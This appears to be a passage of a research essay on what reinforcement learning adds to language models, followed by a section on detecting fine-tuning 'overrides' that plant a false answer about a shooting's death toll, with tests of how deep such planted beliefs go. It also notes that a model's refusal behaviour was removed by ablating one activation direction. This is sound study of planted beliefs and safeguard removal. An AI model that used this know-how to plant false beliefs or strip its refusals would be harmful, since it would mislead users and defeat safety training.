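Recent experiments have made it clearer when training adds something. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong in its most likely answer before training and right afterward. With 64 samples, the base model solved all 29. The problems weren't very hard for it, since a single sample was right 23.5% of the time. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

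*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which methods the models learned before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught some models to solve problems by working forwards, some by working backwards, and some by either method at random. Reinforcement learning then taught the models that had learned both methods to pick the better one for each problem. Models that had learned only one method plateaued on the harder problems, at about 60% accuracy for forwards and 50% for backwards, because they had no better method to switch to.

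GRPO itself is one reason for such ceilings. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If they all fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1% success rate and eight attempts, this happens 92% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems a model loses the ability to solve during training are mainly those where its correct solutions were already this rare.

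Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this limit. They used 256 samples per problem to find problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than in the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions added outside information, though, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

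Liu (2026) proved in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that, under certain conditions, training a model to give better single answers must make its results worse on some problems. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and counting half the time, algebra solves 70% of problems, and counting solves the other 30%. If training raises the share of algebra to 90%, the model's success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rises from 50% to 66%, but its success rate with five attempts falls from 97% to 82%. The proof requires each strategy to be the only way, or by far the best way, to solve some of the problems. A strategy that is at least as good as the others on every problem can spread without making any results worse. The proof also assumes a fixed set of strategies, which partly builds in the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities.

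*AuXSpec* (November 2026) is a counterexample to any general rule. Its 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for computer programs. The version with reinforcement learning did better than the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256. At 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, while the starting model solved only one that the reinforcement learning version never did. The starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning, which may have removed solutions that the base model could still find.

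Even those 33 problems may not have been out of reach. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Finite sampling can't distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one, though the difference matters less to users as the success rate falls. The evidence so far suggests that short reinforcement learning runs in mathematics mostly make existing solutions more frequent, and that longer training or outside guidance can add new ones.

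### What a rare true answer adds

GRPO's limit could also apply to overrides, even though they train the model away from the base model's answer, whereas this training rewards correct answers. Suppose the true answer is 300, but training rewards 12 and penalises 300. Once only 1% of the model's answers say 300, most groups of eight contain none, so training rarely penalises it. A few true answers might then survive for a long time, and a tester could find them with a few hundred samples. Researchers could test this prediction by planting an override using groups of different sizes.

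A rare true answer would be evidence that the knowledge survives if it comes up more often than guessing would explain. It would not show how much else fine-tuning had changed. The table describes two imaginary models that give the same rare true answer.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, 100 samples | 12 in 98, 300 in two | 12 in 98, 300 in two |
| School lesson about the shooting | Uses 300 | Uses 12 |
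| Argument over four turns | Switches to 300 | Defends 12 |
| Further training on cookery articles | Soon says 300 | Still says 12 |

Sampling answers to the direct question can't distinguish these models, although post-training has changed one far more than the other. The other three tests measure how far the override generalises, how well it withstands challenge and how easily further training reverses it. Each test needs its own experiment, with the base model for comparison.

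Consistent answers are also a poor measure of how deeply fine-tuning has changed a model. Llama's instruction-tuned model refused harmful requests almost every time until Du and colleagues removed a single direction in its activations. Planted beliefs can be just as consistent but much harder to remove.

The wording of a rare true answer may be more informative than its frequency. If a response that gives the figure 300 also gives the right date and place and explains how the crowd came to be there, the model can still reconstruct the event. If the response gives 300 but otherwise follows the official story, the model has kept the number but may have lost the reasoning around it. Similarly, a base model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through steps that don't support it.
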